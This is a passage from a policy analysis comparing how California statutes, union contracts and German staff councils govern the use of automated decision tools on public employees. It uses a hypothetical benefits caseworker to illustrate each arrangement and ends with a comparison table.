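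Some of these omissions may be lawful, because the state can withhold details for security reasons and agencies differ over what the definition covers. The head of the technology office told legislators he guessed the list was "smaller than it should be". Even a complete inventory would provide less information than a union could win in an information clause, since the law requires a system's purpose and uses to be listed but not its error rates.

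### California's rules for public employers

On September 30, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several workplace AI bills. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that unions got seven of the nine bills on their list, while Newsom vetoed two on health care workers. Of the bills he signed, the most important for government employees is SB 947, which takes effect on July 1, 2027. It sets the rules itself, whereas Washington's failed HB 1622 would have made public employers bargain over AI.

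The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers the state, counties, cities, school districts and California State University. It covers the University of California only if the regents agree. An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire anyone. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the output with the underlying data or other evidence, such as the employee's work or personnel file. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

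This rule goes further than an ordinary sole-basis clause, which a supervisor can satisfy by signing a form. Suppose the tool's vendor gave each caseworker a reliability score, and Dietz's county wanted to suspend her because hers was low. A supervisor who reviewed 20 of the applications she had released and found that she had been right would have to disregard the score. The rule could protect her judgment about applicants even though it never mentions applicants.

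The statute still has weak points. The reviewer may use the same data that produced the score, so a careless supervisor could confirm a low rating by checking that Dietz had released many applications. The corroboration rule also covers only discipline and termination, so a poor evaluation might fall outside it. A plain count of Dietz's releases might too, because the statute's definition excludes calculators and databases. San José's draft side letter was weaker on evidence but also covered hiring, promotion and evaluation.

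SB 947 improves on a contract most in its enforcement. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to discipline an employee, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. In a grievance, the union would usually have to prove the violation. The state's Labor Commissioner can order temporary relief during an investigation, and public prosecutors can bring cases. Each violation carries a $500 civil penalty, which won't deter a large county, although plaintiffs can seek more in court.

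A union contract can waive the entire statute if it does so explicitly, sets the terms of employment and protects employees from "algorithmic management", which the statute does not define. This exception could let a union negotiate stronger rules suited to its members' work, but a weak union might accept vaguer protection in return for a raise.

Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in 2025. According to HR Dive, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that covered even harmless tools. SB 947 requires employers to notify an employee in writing only after they have relied primarily on an automated system to discipline or fire that employee. Newsom presumably found this narrower rule easier to accept, but it doesn't require employers to warn unions about a new system.

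A separate bill, AB 2656, would give them that warning. According to LegiList's *AB 2656*, certain state and local employers would have to give public employees' unions 45 days' written notice before developing or buying AI covered by the bill. The bill cleared the Assembly in May 2026, the last step recorded in LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB2656* (2026).

Two other new laws keep people in public jobs. SB 928 prohibits California State University from replacing faculty with AI, and AB 2148 requires public school employees and contractors to be people (California Federation of Labor Unions, 2026). The university's faculty union had been seeking a similar ban in its contract talks, so SB 928 gives it part of what it wanted without a contract agreement. Students may benefit from having a human teacher, but software could still do much of the teacher's work, as it could under the City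 University of New York's rule on instructors.

California's unions won their clearest protections on decisions about employees, and SEIU California opposed a bill on human involvement in benefit denials. Legislators can protect benefit applicants without a union's help. But in California and New York, unions have been among the groups pushing hardest for laws on AI in government work, and the laws that lasted mostly reflect union members' interests.

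### Staff councils in Germany

If Dietz worked for a German federal agency, she could vote for its staff council, or *Personalrat*. The council represents the agency's employees whether or not they belong to a union. Unions can nominate candidates, but they negotiate pay separately, and the council may not call a strike. The council's power comes from co-determination, which means management needs its consent before acting on subjects listed in the law. Germany's states have their own versions of these rules for state and local employees.

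The Federal Staff Representation Act gives the staff council co-determination over the introduction and use of technical equipment intended to monitor employees' behavior or performance. The courts read "intended" broadly, so the Act covers equipment that is objectively capable of monitoring staff, even if management promises never to use it that way.

Dietz's tool would almost certainly be covered because it counts her releases. So would much other office software, since it often records who did what and when. This gives German councils a say in decisions about AI that most American unions lack. Dietz's council could refuse consent until management agreed to stop showing the count to supervisors, or to delete it after a month.

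If management and the council cannot agree, they take the dispute up through the agency's hierarchy and then to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers of members from each side and a neutral chair. Management normally has to wait for the outcome before acting, except for provisional measures that cannot be put off. The board's decision is binding on some subjects, but on others the board can only make a recommendation to the agency's leadership. California's fact-finding panels, by contrast, can never bind the employer.

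Management and the staff council can also put their terms in a service agreement, which resembles a labor contract on a single subject. The agreement could bar the use of release counts in evaluations, give staff access to the tool's documentation and require training. If management bypassed the council, the council could take the matter to an administrative court.

The council's right under the monitoring rule depends on what the software can record about employees. The rule therefore requires consent for an accurate tool that logs their keystrokes, but it may not require consent for a tool that wrongly rejects applicants and records nothing about staff. A vendor could avoid the rule by removing the log, which would also remove the best evidence of whether anyone had reviewed the tool's decisions.

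The constitution also limits co-determination. In a ruling of May 24, 1995, on a Schleswig-Holstein state law, the Federal Constitutional Court held that officials who exercise public authority must be answerable to the people through their elected representatives. Co-determination may therefore cover only internal measures, and only as far as employees' interests in their working conditions justify it. The more a measure affects the agency's duties to the public, the more control must remain with accountable officials. On the most important matters, a conciliation board may only make recommendations.

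The court's concern resembles the objection that public-sector bargaining lets a union set policy without the voters, but it leads to graded limits on a council's say rather than a general ban. In Dietz's office, the release count is largely an internal matter, so the council could have a strong say over it. The cutoff of 70 decides which families wait for food benefits, so officials would have to keep the final say over it. A rule that a caseworker must decide every application falls between the two. The council could defend it as a limit on workload and blame, while management could answer that it mainly affects how the state treats applicants.

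Norway's 1980 contract for state employees made much the same distinction. Leaving such decisions to accountable officials protects applicants only if those officials pay attention to the tool's mistakes, and they may have bought the tool themselves.

In October 2022, representatives of European unions and employers in central government tried to set a common standard for such systems by signing an agreement on digitalization, which includes the principle that people should remain in control of AI. The agreement becomes binding EU law only if the European Commission proposes it and the member states' governments adopt it in the Council. In a 2021 case about an earlier agreement on central government workers' rights, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the Commission may decline to propose such agreements. Unless that happens, it is up to the signatories' national members to carry out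 the principle, and a caseworker could not rely on it as EU law to stop the use of an AI tool.

### Contracts, statutes and staff councils compared

The table shows the oversight each arrangement would offer over a tool like Dietz's. The entry for contracts assumes terms like those in the stronger signed American agreements.

| Arrangement | Coverage | Power to delay | Remedy | Standing for the affected resident |
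|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor contract | Whatever both sides sign, mostly matters affecting staff | Only if the contract or bargaining law requires talks first | Arbitration, if the contract allows it | Normally none |
| New York's LOADinG Act, as amended | Job losses and existing duties transferred to AI | None stated | Probably a labor board charge or a grievance; untested | None in the act |
| California's SB 947, from July 2027 | Discipline and firing based on automated output | Temporary orders from the Labor Commissioner | Civil penalties and court action by public officials | None for decisions about residents |
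| German federal staff council | Technology able to monitor staff | Strong, since management normally needs consent | Conciliation board or administrative court | None in the council's procedure |
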